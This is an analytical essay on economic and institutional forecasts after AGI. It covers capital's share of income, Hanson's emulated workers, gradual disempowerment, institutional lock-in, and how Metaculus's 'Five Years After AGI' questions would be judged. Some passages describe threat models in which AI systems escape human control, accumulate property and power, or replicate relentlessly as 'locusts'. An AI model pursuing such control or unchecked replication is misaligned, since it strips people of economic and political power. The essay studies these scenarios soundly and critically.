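Some economists doubt the deduction even if property is safe. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Brian Albrecht points out that capital's share can rise without reaching 100%. Investors add capital only while its return covers wear and obsolescence, plus perhaps 3–5% a year to compensate them for waiting. If land or something else runs short and the return falls below that level, they stop adding it. Capital's share might then settle at 50%, 60% or 70%.

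Rapid progress in AI makes last year's machines obsolete, so investors need a higher return. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, compared with the old rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital. So the technology that makes capital a better substitute for labour also makes it more expensive to keep, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

Economic Forces also treats it as obvious that labour becomes worthless if capital is a perfect substitute for it. This seems mistaken. In Restrepo's model, computers are perfect substitutes for people in every job, but people still earn a wage because compute is scarce. Labour's share of income goes to zero there only because compute keeps growing.

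A different doubt is about what people will want to buy. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers someone who enjoys machine-made goods, K, and things like concerts that only humans can provide, L. Their satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e<sup>−K</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−L</sup>).

Machine-made goods can give this person ten times as much satisfaction as concerts, and they could live happily without any concerts. But once they have enough machine-made goods, one more is worth almost nothing to them. Prices reflect the value of one more unit, so if L stays at 1, labour's share of spending is 12% when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Machines become more plentiful, as in Restrepo's model, but labour's share approaches 100% instead of zero.

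Trammell still thinks the share will probably fall, because inventors keep finding new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead their descendants bought cars and smartphones. Concerts also take time, and people may prefer to spend it on far better entertainment from machines. But when Trammell repeated this prediction in a June 2026 interview with Patel, he added that "it could go either way".

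Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, took part in the same interview and is more hopeful about human work. Imas (2026), in *What will be scarce?*, uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where a human's involvement adds to the value. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more highly if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, while the value of the AI-made one didn't change. This suggests that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist, at least now, while AI art is a novelty. Imas told Patel that economists don't have the data to say how many jobs are like this.

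The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks Trammell and Patel are inconsistent. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he notes that they expect people to resent others' greater wealth even when their own material needs are met. He argues that if that part of human nature survives, so should the desire for other people's company and for things other people have made, which would create jobs. He is probably right that there would be some jobs, but he doesn't show how much of national income would go to the people doing them. A million musicians could be paid for their work even if labour's share of income were 1%.

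### Property rights as an assumption

The disagreements so far have been about substitution, returns and tastes, which are familiar to economists. Other critics object that Trammell and Patel take for granted the institutions that AGI is most likely to change.

Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* lists the unstated assumptions of the essay it criticizes: humans go on owning most of the capital, they can still make sensible decisions about it while surrounded by far more capable minds, and everyone respects private property forever, however large the holdings become. Mowshowitz grants that the conclusion follows by "basic math" if all this is true, but he doesn't believe that it is.

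His most interesting objection is about AI systems owning property. If the law lets them, they will probably be the best investors and will spend little on themselves, so they will end up with nearly everything. In the example of the two groups, if group A consists of companies that AI systems own and run, and they reinvest all their profits, the world's wealth moves from humans to machines by the same arithmetic, only faster. If the law doesn't let AI systems own property, Mowshowitz thinks they will find it hard to do business, and the property system may stop working well. The assumption of human ownership therefore greatly affects which owners end up rich, but the claim that the most patient investors end up rich doesn't depend on it.

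Thompson raises a similar doubt in Stratechery. He finds it odd that AI would become so capable and yet remain under human control and subject to property laws as people understood them in 2025. He considers it more realistic that humans would lose control. If they didn't, he would expect the abundance AI created to change people's ideas about property considerably. Either outcome would interrupt the steady growth of fortunes, because property law would stop mattering or voters would rewrite it.

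Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* explains that a property right is, in practice, often a row in a database run by a state or a company. The row matters because the state can detect violations of the right, has the force to stop them and is willing to use it. Suppose you own shares in a robot factory, and AI systems run the share registry, the courts and the police. You receive your share of the profits only if those systems, or whoever controls them, honour your entry in the registry. So an economist who assumes stable property is also assuming something about governance and power.

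Trammell and Patel acknowledge the worry that citizens will lose their political influence once nobody needs their work. They reply that power may also come from the ability to destroy things, and that this ability could stay widespread, for example because AI makes it easier to engineer viruses. *Dos Capital* endorses Kulveit's answer that humans' share of the useful capacity for violence will also go to zero, so their threats won't work.

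Their more general reply is that they were not trying to predict everything. The current version of the essay, which they have edited since publication, says "Our aim is just to explore what follows" if one accepts Piketty's model and AI brings about growth driven by capital. This is a good defence of the reasoning, because "If property is secure and capital replaces labour, the most patient savers will own nearly everything" can be true even if property turns out not to be secure.

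Trammell and Patel recommend that anyone who wants a large share of future wealth start accumulating capital as early as possible, and they call a steep global tax on capital essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. A reader can't decide whether to act on either without knowing how likely the premises are. If property rights probably won't last, it may be wiser to spend the money now or to work on making them last. Imas said in the interview with Patel that his and Trammell's models contain no political economy at all, so they can't be used to estimate how likely property rights are to last.

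### Ten assumptions at 60%

Like Seb Krier, Kulveit warns against stacking assumptions. If an analysis depends on ten assumptions that are each 60% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. An analysis that makes the most likely assumption on every point can therefore describe a world that almost certainly won't exist.

The calculation is correct if the assumptions are independent, but these probably aren't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humans keep control of advanced AI. If they do, each of ten assumptions about property, courts, taxes and so on has a 90% chance of being right, and if they don't, each has a 30% chance. Each is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all ten are right is about 17%, nearly thirty times what it would be if they were independent, because they tend to be right or wrong together. If they were always right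 or wrong together, the chance would be 60%.

Assumptions can also undermine each other, which makes the chance lower than 0.6%. Kulveit gives the example of economists who say that comparative advantage will keep human labour relevant, while treating AI as capital that anyone can buy and copy. A lawyer who types quickly still hires a typist, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on legal work. An AI system that can copy itself doesn't face that choice, because it can do both jobs for the cost of running another copy. Humans would still have a comparative advantage in something, but Kulveit thinks their pay could be one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage if AI did all their work as cheaply as it now does dull copywriting. In Restrepo's model, copywriters' pay could fall that far, but average pay could not unless some other input, such as land or energy, was also scarce.

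Some assumptions may not matter to the result. If only three of the ten could change it, the chance that those three all hold is 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or 22%. How many matter depends on the conclusion. A prediction that labour's share will fall doesn't depend on whether humans or AI systems own the robots, or on whether the rich save more than the poor. Nearly all the assumptions matter, though, to a prediction that your great-grandchildren will own a galaxy because you bought the right shares.

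The 0.6% is the chance that the whole argument is sound, not the chance that its conclusion is true, since a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. Kulveit calls these ten assumptions crucial because a mistake about any of them can flip the result. But if every mistake did flip a yes-or-no answer, two mistakes would cancel out, and the answer would be right almost exactly half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

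In what is evidently his own comment under the essay, Kulveit puts the chance that Trammell and Patel's central assumptions are true at about 1 in 100. He doesn't show how he reached that number. It may be reasonable, or even too high, for the claim about who will own the galaxies, but it seems much too low for the claim that capital's share will rise.

### Broad analyses and narrow ones

Kulveit thinks there are two honest ways to deal with the problem. One way is to broaden the analysis to include whatever each assumption depends on. If the result depends on property, the economist also studies governance, and if governance depends on force, the economist studies military technology too and assigns probabilities to the possibilities. This is very difficult, but Kulveit considers it necessary for anyone who wants to make forecasts or recommend policies. The other way is to narrow the analysis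 to one mechanism, state every assumption and mark clearly where the model stops applying.

He objects to people presenting a narrow analysis as a broad one, which they usually do unintentionally. A paper contains careful mathematics and a list of assumptions, but people who summarise it or post about it on social media then extend its conclusion far beyond what the assumptions support. For example, "The labour share converges to zero in a competitive economy with unlimited growth in compute" becomes "AI will make workers irrelevant".

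By this standard, Restrepo's chapter is mostly a good narrow analysis. It numbers its premises and states where the argument about total wages breaks down. It is less explicit about ownership. When Restrepo proposes treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns, he assumes a government able and willing to take those returns from the people who control the computers.

Even a model as simple as the two-group example can be broadened. The saving rates alone give a date about 230 years from now. With a 1% yearly risk of expropriation added, the chance of getting there at all is 10%. A broader version would let that risk depend on how unequal the economy had become, because voters and generals may both be more likely to try to seize a fortune once it makes up most of the world's wealth. Nobody has the data to estimate that relationship for an economy run by machines, but even a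 guess would be better than the zero that most growth models use.

Kulveit names Anton Korinek as an economist who avoids the mistake. Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) considers several futures. It models work as tasks of varying complexity, with machines mastering more and more complex ones. If there are enough tasks of ever greater complexity, people always have something to do that machines can't, and wages may rise forever. If human abilities have a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can fall before that if firms automate tasks faster than they build up capital, because too many workers then compete for the remaining tasks. A shortage of something in fixed supply, such as land, makes the fall worse.

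The wage collapse need not contradict Restrepo, because he compares wages after AGI with wages before computers did any work, not with their peak during the transition to AGI. Korinek and Suh's scenarios also suggest what to measure during that transition, such as whether automation is outpacing investment.

Imas similarly recommends using models backwards, starting from an outcome and asking what would have to be true for it to happen. His reason, he told Patel, is that economists have been terrible at forecasting. In the early nineteenth century, for example, David Ricardo feared that machines would cause mass unemployment. Machines did take over the jobs he had in mind, but the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have work is now close to its record high. Imas applied his method to a widely read scenario from the research firm Citrini, in which AI puts so many office workers out of work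 that the economy shrinks. For that to happen, the AI's owners would have to run out of things they wanted to buy and also stop investing, even though machines had just become far more productive. Imas thinks this very unlikely. He doesn't rule out mass unemployment in a growing economy, which requires neither condition.

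## Predictions from competition and from lasting control

Two arguments about future institutions don't require the forecaster to predict particular elections, inventions or wars. Some writers argue from selection that whatever spreads fastest will eventually dominate, even if nobody planned it or likes it. A biologist can use the same reasoning to predict that bacteria in a hospital will become resistant to an antibiotic, without knowing which bacterium will mutate or when, because the resistant ones will survive and multiply. Other writers think AI could let someone fix an institution in place for a very long time.

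### From cheap copies to low wages

Hanson (2016) made the most detailed prediction of this kind in *The Age of Em*. An em, or brain emulation, is a computer model that copies the signals in a particular person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and that their owners can copy them and run them at different speeds, but that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them much. He also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive. This last assumption now looks wrong, since AI software already does a good deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. But his argument about wages depends only on firms being able to copy workers, so it applies to AI agents too.

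Firms will make another copy of an em whenever it can earn more than it costs to run. Each new copy competes with the existing ones, so wages fall until copying stops being worthwhile. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage would then cover the rent on the hardware, the copy's share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose training an em lawyer costs $500,000 and each copy works for 50,000 hours. A single copy has to earn $10 an hour to repay the training, but if there are 100,000 copies, each has to earn only a hundredth of a cent an hour.

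Restrepo's model has much the same rule, but wages can stay high because computing power stays scarce. In Hanson's economy, factories keep building computers until they are cheap. Biological humans can't live on what an em earns, so they have to live off their investments. Hanson expects their total wealth to rise fast, even as their share of the world's wealth falls.

Hanson deduces new institutions from the same competition. Ems do most of their work through "spurs", copies made at the start of a workday that end or retire by its close. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes Hanson on this arrangement: "When life is cheap, death can be cheap as well". All the copies of one person form a "clan". Clans handle finance, legal liability and politics because their members trust each other more than relatives do today. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans.

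Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly, and suggests weighting votes by each em's speed. Since an em's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed, splitting into many slow copies wouldn't gain anyone extra votes. This might solve the problem of copied voters, but votes would then roughly follow spending on hardware, and Hanson says the scheme would need intrusive monitoring.

He grants that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent the low wages, but thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. Local laws wouldn't be enough. He told Gizmodo that a minimum wage could raise ems' pay, but could disadvantage the places that adopted one.

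Suppose two em cities start out equally large, but a minimum wage slows one of them, so its economy doubles every five weeks instead of every four. After two years, the other city is 37 times as large and produces 97% of their combined output. But the city with the minimum wage has also grown nearly two-million-fold. It has become a small part of the world economy without becoming poor or having to change its law. For its law to disappear, the larger city would have to conquer it, lure away its residents or outbid it for something scarce, such as energy. So differences in growth can show which institutions will be typical, but a forecaster needs a further argument to conclude that the others will die out.

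### What critics made of the ems

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that Hanson didn't take selection far enough. Hanson often infers how ems will behave from how people behave, but employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people. Caplan asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" candidates, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, he argues, most of the book's details would be roughly the opposite of what would happen. In a follow-up on Econlib (2016), he called it silly to talk about ems' love lives and religion.

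In his book, Hanson expects ems to be married and religious because productive people tend to be, and he thinks brains are too complex for designers to remove any large human capacity completely. This is a reasonable guess about the first ems but less convincing for later ones, because marriage may help today's workers for reasons that don't apply to a copy that exists for one afternoon.

Caplan also complained that only about 2% of the book is about biological humans. Hanson explains that they are marginal to the em economy, which makes their fate harder to predict. The theory is therefore least informative about the people most readers care about. The two disagreed less about wages. In another Econlib post, Caplan reports that they almost completely agreed in conversation that biological humans might stay rich while most of their digital descendants lived near subsistence.

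Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a blog review of the book of the same name, says one of the book's most doubtful assumptions is that human-level intelligence is hard to understand. It also calls the book too conservative to deal with later eras, when stranger minds may dominate. If engineers can design minds from scratch, the argument for low wages gets stronger, but there is less reason to expect marriage, religion or anything else that ems inherit from people.

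Some people who read drafts of Hanson's book objected that nobody can foresee social change, or at least not among creatures smarter than us. Hanson replies in the book that past forecasters have shown that people can "at least dimly foresee" the social effects of disruptive technologies. The science fiction writers' poor record on social predictions fits the word "dimly". Other readers asked why they should care about a future that isn't about them or their children. Hanson asks them to try to see the em world as its residents would before disowning those residents. This responds to readers who find the em world repellent, but it gives no reason to think that world is more likely.

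Hanson uses standard theories to work out one detail, then assumes that detail when working out the next, so the warning about stacked assumptions applies much more to some of his predictions than to others. His prediction of low wages comes near the start of the chain and needs only a few assumptions, but his prediction that ems will be early risers needs many more.

### Values that cost something

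Low wages for copied workers need not be a disaster if the owners have good values and use the proceeds well. In "Can Goodness Compete?", a keynote at the July 2025 workshop on civilisation after AGI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether such owners would still have any power in the long run.

Some competition leaves everyone worse off. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so both have a reason to want an agreement they could trust. In *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, Schaeffer (2025), an attendee, noted that it isn't at all clear how often such coordination would succeed.

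Agreements help less if good values are a disadvantage. AI safety researchers call the view that good values aren't a disadvantage the "strategy-stealing assumption", because people with good values can copy whatever works for people with bad ones. For example, a charity and a gangster can buy the same shares and spend the profits differently. But somebody who refuses to lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying.

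Carlsmith's extreme example is a "locust", which *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes as someone who wants to use all resources to replicate as fast as possible. A locust never has to stop reinvesting its resources, whereas anyone who wants resources for another purpose eventually does. Offering it a share of the savings can't persuade it to slow down, because it has no other use for them.

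Even if nobody intends it, AI systems that value growth most will gradually become more common if systems differ slightly in how much they value it and their copies inherit the difference. This matters less if territory is much easier to defend than to capture in war, because slower growers can then keep whatever they reach first.

### Governments and companies that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the argument from competition to existing institutions. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states mostly serve people because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, boycotting companies or going on strike, and because these systems depend on human work, as governments depend on their taxpayers and soldiers.

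If AI does the work, that dependence ends. People's deliberate influence shrinks too, because a strike by workers nobody needs achieves nothing and a boycott by people with little money achieves hardly more. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that let AI decide faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect that, even if no AI system rebels, people who resist these pressures will eventually lose out to those who don't.

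Their milder outcome is "relative disempowerment", in which people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. They compare it to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, while the cultures are marginal within modern states. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Differences in growth are enough to produce the milder outcome, which is like that of the em city with a minimum wage. The worse one also requires competition for something scarce, and laws that fail to protect people's share of it.

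The claim about dependence has some historical support. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, argues that weapons have become so expensive that only governments with broad popular belief behind them can afford enough to compete with other great powers. It says this is unlikely to stay true once states can mass-produce smart weapons. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho argues that elites who no longer need workers would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to support a universal basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

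Oil offers a partial test, because it lets a government fund itself without taxing many workers. Several oil-rich monarchies have never had a powerful parliament. But Norway was already a democracy when oil companies made their first big find there in 1969, and it still is one. Norway's government still needs its people for nearly everything except revenue, so its case shows only that one form of dependence can weaken without democracy collapsing.

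In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes things worse, whereas in reality people notice what is happening, argue about what it means and organise against it. Jedlička thinks that just expecting advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, the "social singularity" of the title, before the technology arrives. The paper borrows an image from Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

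Carvalho's account of the industrial revolution includes an example of the feedback that Jedlička finds missing. Industrialisation brought the threat of socialist revolutions, and advanced economies built welfare states to prevent them.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection that people would notice and resist. They reply that companies will weaken resistance by using their profits from AI to influence governments and public opinion. This shows that resistance would be difficult, but it doesn't show that it would fail. A bigger problem for Jedlička is that governments had a reason to listen to factory workers because they could stop production. People may lose that leverage once employers and armies no longer need them, so they may have to win protections before then.

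### Competition between states

Even a government that wants to protect its people may be at a disadvantage if it does. Schaeffer recorded MacInnes's argument, from work with Dafoe, that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well the society competes, so competition selects among institutions over time. A technology that seems benign can therefore leave people worse off if it gives harmful institutions an advantage.

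Farming may be an example. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, but farming could feed far more people per square kilometre than foraging, so farming societies outnumbered and displaced their neighbours.

Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The premises are close to platitudes, but the conclusion isn't, because most people expect useful technologies to make life better. MacInnes limited the conclusion to "sufficiently competitive conditions", so forecasters can't infer much from the argument until someone estimates how competitive conditions will be.

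*Technological Change and the International System*, which covers two hundred years of technology adoption, found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states, partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. This is limited evidence that twenty AI powers would feel more pressure than two. Patell's reply to MacInnes also depends on there being only two states. Even in that case, it shows that an equilibrium with good welfare exists but doesn't show that the two rivals will reach it.

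Selection among states can also be very slow. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over other ways of organising politics. For example, standard weights and measures strengthened their economies, which helped them wage war. Someone in 1400 might have correctly predicted that such states would prevail over leagues of trading cities and independent city-states, but still been wrong about the date by centuries. The Hanseatic League, a league of trading cities, held its last general assembly in 1669, and the city-state of Venice stayed independent until 1797.

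Selection works only if institutions vary, if successful ones pass on their features, and if nobody can stop the competition. AI could make successful institutions much easier to copy. A good company is hard to reproduce today because much of what makes it work is in its employees' heads, but an owner could copy a company of AI agents exactly. AI could also reduce variation if most companies and governments come to rely on the same two or three models.

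The most doubtful condition is that nobody can stop the competition. A national law can stop companies from removing human oversight to compete, as labour laws stop them from employing children. Competition between countries is harder to stop, because there is no world government to pass such a law.

### Making an institution last

Lock-in is a state in which an institution or set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. *What is lock-in*, a forum post that compares definitions, gives the physicist Jess Riedel's definition of an extreme case, a world in which a single AGI-based agency makes decisions at the highest level and its values never change.

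In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would let an institution pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Past institutions have ended because their leaders died, successors reinterpreted the founders' aims, officials rebelled or enemies invaded. They argue that AGI could remove each of these causes.

Computers can store the founders' aims with almost no errors. Suppose ten archives each hold a copy of a constitution, each archive has a 1% chance of burning down in any year, and robots replace any lost copy before the next year begins. If the fires are independent, the chance that all ten archives burn down in the same year is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or one in a hundred billion billion. But if a war that destroys every archive also has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the constitution will last about 10,000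 years on average, even with more copies.

A perfect copy of a constitution doesn't settle cases its founders never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could also store emulations of people whose judgement the founders trusted, and consult them about new cases. It could restart them from the original copy each time so that their views wouldn't drift. The emulations might still disagree with each other, or be unable to understand a world a million years after their own, but they would be a much better guide than a written text.

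AI workers would then carry out the institution's decisions. They wouldn't grow old, and supervisors could compare them with stored originals and replace any whose goals had changed. A dictator with a loyal AI army would no longer depend on human soldiers, who might refuse to shoot.

The remaining threat comes from outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues therefore limit their strongest claim to the case where a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They also assume that developers can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given. If developers fail, goals that nobody chose might still be locked in.

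These conditions are hard to meet, because even small risks add up over such long periods. At a yearly risk of 1%, an institution has a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million, it needs a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. Nobody could verify a risk that small by watching the institution for a few decades. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

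Institutions have always changed, partly because people died and soldiers disobeyed. AGI might remove those causes, so past change isn't a good argument against lock-in. A lock-in of a thousand years would also be much easier to achieve than one of a million, and would matter nearly as much to anyone forecasting the next few centuries.

### Which argument would apply

Arguments from competition and from lasting control often lead to opposite forecasts. Suppose every country has a law that only humans may own companies, but companies owned by AI systems would grow faster. If nobody can stop the competition, some country will repeal the law, its economy will outgrow the others, and human-owned companies will become a tiny part of the world economy. If a world authority can enforce the law everywhere, the law might last longer than humans have existed.

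Selection gives the forecaster some idea of what the surviving institutions will be like, since they have to be good at competing. Lock-in doesn't, because an authority powerful enough to preserve human ownership could just as easily preserve slavery. The forecaster therefore has to predict who will control that authority and what they will want. Stopping harmful competition is risky for the same reason. Schaeffer's notes on Carlsmith describe constraining competition as the classic answer to locusts, but anyone with enough power to stop locusts everywhere could probably stop political opponents too.

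Which argument applies depends partly on how evenly AI power is spread. If one state or alliance controls most of the world's advanced chips when AGI arrives, it may be able to impose rules on everyone else, but getting ten rival states with similar AI systems to accept the same rules would be much harder.

It also matters whether an authority could detect people breaking the rules. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, but a small computer running a few forbidden copies is not. If a few copies can do serious damage or multiply quickly, enforcement requires watching nearly everyone. Hanson considers that hard, though a government with millions of AI inspectors might manage it.

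Researchers can already start to study whether AI systems keep their goals as they learn and make successors. Stable goals would make lock-in easier, while drifting goals would create the variation that selection needs, even inside an institution that started with complete control.

If defence is much easier than attack, no one can force a single set of institutions on the whole world or conquer even a slow-growing country. Each country could then keep its own institutions for a very long time, and the world might contain both locked-in democracies and locked-in dictatorships.

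How much an institution slows growth matters most where competition continues. If human oversight slows growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, a country with oversight will take about 700 years to fall to half the size of an initially equal rival without it. If oversight slows growth by ten percentage points a year, it will take about seven years.

Competition might also end in lock-in. Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that rivalry between states makes war increasingly destructive and so pushes them towards a single world state. If Wendt is right, the date of lock-in would greatly affect which institutions last. An agreement between governments soon after AGI might preserve institutions that human voters had helped to choose. A world state that formed only after fifty years of rivalry between AI-run states would probably preserve whatever had helped the winning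 state prevail.

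## Public forecasting questions about the years after AGI

Arguments from competition and lock-in rarely give a probability for a particular institution. Metaculus' forecasters have supplied some probabilities in *Five Years After AGI*, a series of 33 questions that opened on 22 July 2024 as a "focus week" on the website. *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, which announced the series, says that the leaders of AGI companies talk readily about scientific advances but seem deliberately vague about how much power their companies will have. Metaculus hoped that forecasting these things would help people plan for them.

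Forecasters on Metaculus give a probability for a yes-or-no question, and spread probability over the possible values for a quantity such as economic growth. The site combines their answers into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus isn't a prediction market, because forecasters don't buy or sell anything.

### What the forecasters expect

Metaculus showed the following estimates, nearly all of which assume that AGI hasn't caused human extinction. For quantities, the range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so forecasters think the true value is about as likely to fall outside it as inside.

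| Five years after AGI | Estimate | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 25% chance | 181 | July 2026 |
| World economic growth | 7.4% a year (3.4–11.6%) | 35 | July 2026 |
| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7% (17.7–55.6%) | 28 | July 2026 |
| People in extreme poverty | 6.5% (3.2–8.3%) | 35 | July 2026 |
| Humans extinct | 1% chance | 168 | July 2026 |
| Amount of democracy | 13% (8.2–25.3%) | 36 | November 2025 |
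| One AI company dominates the world economy | 6% chance | 70 | November 2025 |
| An AI company is a military power | 6% chance | 59 | November 2025 |
| A "long reflection" is underway | 5% chance | 31 | November 2025 |

The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in 23 years. At 7.4% it would double in just under ten years. But the forecasters give a 25% chance that growth will be below 3.4%, so they take seriously the possibility that AGI will barely affect growth in its first five years.

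In *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?*, will_aldred (2024) asked for an amount of democracy, not the chance that it survives. The 13% estimate is probably the share of the world's people who will live in liberal democracies. A related question listed beside it gives 1.05 billion such people for 2023, about 13% of the world's population. If this reading is right, the central estimate is that the share will be roughly the same five years after AGI as it was in 2023.

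A median can also hide disagreement. Thirty-two people had answered Metaculus' question *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* by October 2024. Their median forecast was 7% but their mean was 14.1%, so some of them must have given probabilities far above 7%. The median had fallen to 3% by July 2025 and was back up to 6% by November.

The estimate for a universal basic income (UBI) has moved more. It was 20% in November 2025, with 80 forecasters. A listing from early 2026, preserved by the reference site Longterm Wiki, shows 35% and a ten-point change in a single week. By July the estimate was 25%. The number of forecasters more than doubled over this period, and the published figure doesn't show how much of the movement came from new people rather than new information.

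Some of the answers don't fit together well. Forecasters put world output per person at $25,700 if only biological humans count, and at $23,800 if digital humans count too. If both estimates assume the same total output, they imply around 700 million digital humans, about 8% of the number of biological ones. Yet the forecasters give only a 4.5% chance that anyone will have uploaded a human mind by then. They may have had some other kind of digital human in mind. But only 17 or 18 people answered each of the output questions, and they may not have been the same people, so the difference is more likely to be noise than a prediction.

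### What would start the clock

To judge what happened five years after AGI, someone must first decide when AGI arrived. The site's main question on this is Matthew_Barnett's (2020) *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Manifold's copy for bettors, under the same title, quotes some of the criteria. A single unified system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who exchange text, images and audio with it try to tell it from a human. The other requirements, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, are high scores on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and APPS (programming problems), and enough skill with a robot to assemble a model car.

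Passing these tests isn't the same as being able to do most economically valuable work. An AI system could do nearly all office work and still fail to assemble the car. According to the summary, a system could also pass every test but be unable to work independently enough to replace employees.

Suppose the five years start when a system meets these criteria. If a system meets them in 2029 but companies take ten years to put it to use, there will probably be no UBI in 2034. The question would resolve as "no", and we would have learned very little about whether governments introduce a UBI once machines do most of the work. The criteria also require a public announcement, so the five years could start late if a company kept its system secret.

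A question writer can choose a trigger more relevant to the outcome than AGI. The play-money market *Which UBI policy will be adopted after mass unemployment due to AI?* starts from unemployment, and relies on a major economic body such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to establish that it has happened. But someone has to decide whether AI caused the unemployment, and statisticians may disagree. And if a government introduced a UBI early enough to prevent mass unemployment, the trigger might never happen.

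### Who would judge, and from what

Only administrators can resolve questions on Metaculus. In its competitions, the final decision is at Metaculus' "sole discretion" (Metaculus, 2025). For a few especially important questions, the site appoints a Resolution Council of one or more named people to decide the answer. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise writers to say what happens if a data source disappears, and normally rule out any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

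If a source is missing and the question doesn't say what to do, Metaculus tries to find a "functional equivalent". If nobody can establish what happened, the question resolves as "ambiguous". If the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, or one of its key assumptions fails, the administrators annul it. Nobody gets a score on an ambiguous or annulled question.

These rules work well for US employment. An administrator could look up the official figure in a minute. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics closed, a private survey might be a reasonable substitute. The main difficulty would be deciding whether to count digital minds as part of the population. A question can specify this in advance, as the two questions about output per person do.

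Replacing a source for democracy is riskier. V-Dem classes countries with about 13% of the world's people as liberal democracies, while the research group Freedom House rates countries with about 20% as "free". If V-Dem closed and an administrator used Freedom House instead, the answer could rise by half even if no country had changed. Neither organisation has had to define democracy for a world in which minds can be copied.

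A "long reflection" is a proposed period in which humanity puts off irreversible decisions while it works out what it values. No agency measures whether one is happening. Suppose governments agree not to settle other planets for twenty years and hold yearly conferences on the future of humanity, while AI companies carry on as before. People would disagree about whether that counts. The guidelines recommend Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who saw the future perfectly could say for certain whether the event had happened. Unless the criteria list specific events, this question fails the test, so the 5% is partly a forecast of how generous the judge will be. The same is true of *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?*, also by will_aldred, which stood at 11%.

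All of this also assumes that Metaculus, or a successor, will still exist after AGI and that people will still accept its rulings.

### If AGI comes too late

The series' questions close on 1 January 2036, and most are scheduled to resolve that day. If AGI arrives after 1 January 2031, five years won't have passed by then. In October 2025, Metaculus' median date for AGI was October 2033, so most of the probability was on AGI arriving too late. The median had moved to 8 November 2030 by July 2026, with a quarter of the probability after October 2036, and to 15 April 2030 by early December 2026. The chance that AGI will arrive after 1 January 2031 is probably still not much below a half.

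Administrators don't have to resolve a question on its scheduled date, which the site describes as often an approximation. If AGI arrived in 2034, they could wait until 2039 to resolve a question. But forecasters can't update their answers once a question closes, so unless the administrators also extended the closing date, they would be scoring forecasts that were at least three years old.

If they annulled the questions instead, forecasts would be scored only if AGI came early. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to come before 2031 and after it, and gives a UBI a 15% chance if AGI comes early, because governments will have had little time to prepare, and a 35% chance if it comes late. The forecaster's probability of a UBI five years after AGI is 25%, but answering 15% would give the best expected score. A reader couldn't tell whether an answer was about AGI at any date or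 only early AGI.

### Why forecasters might not try hard

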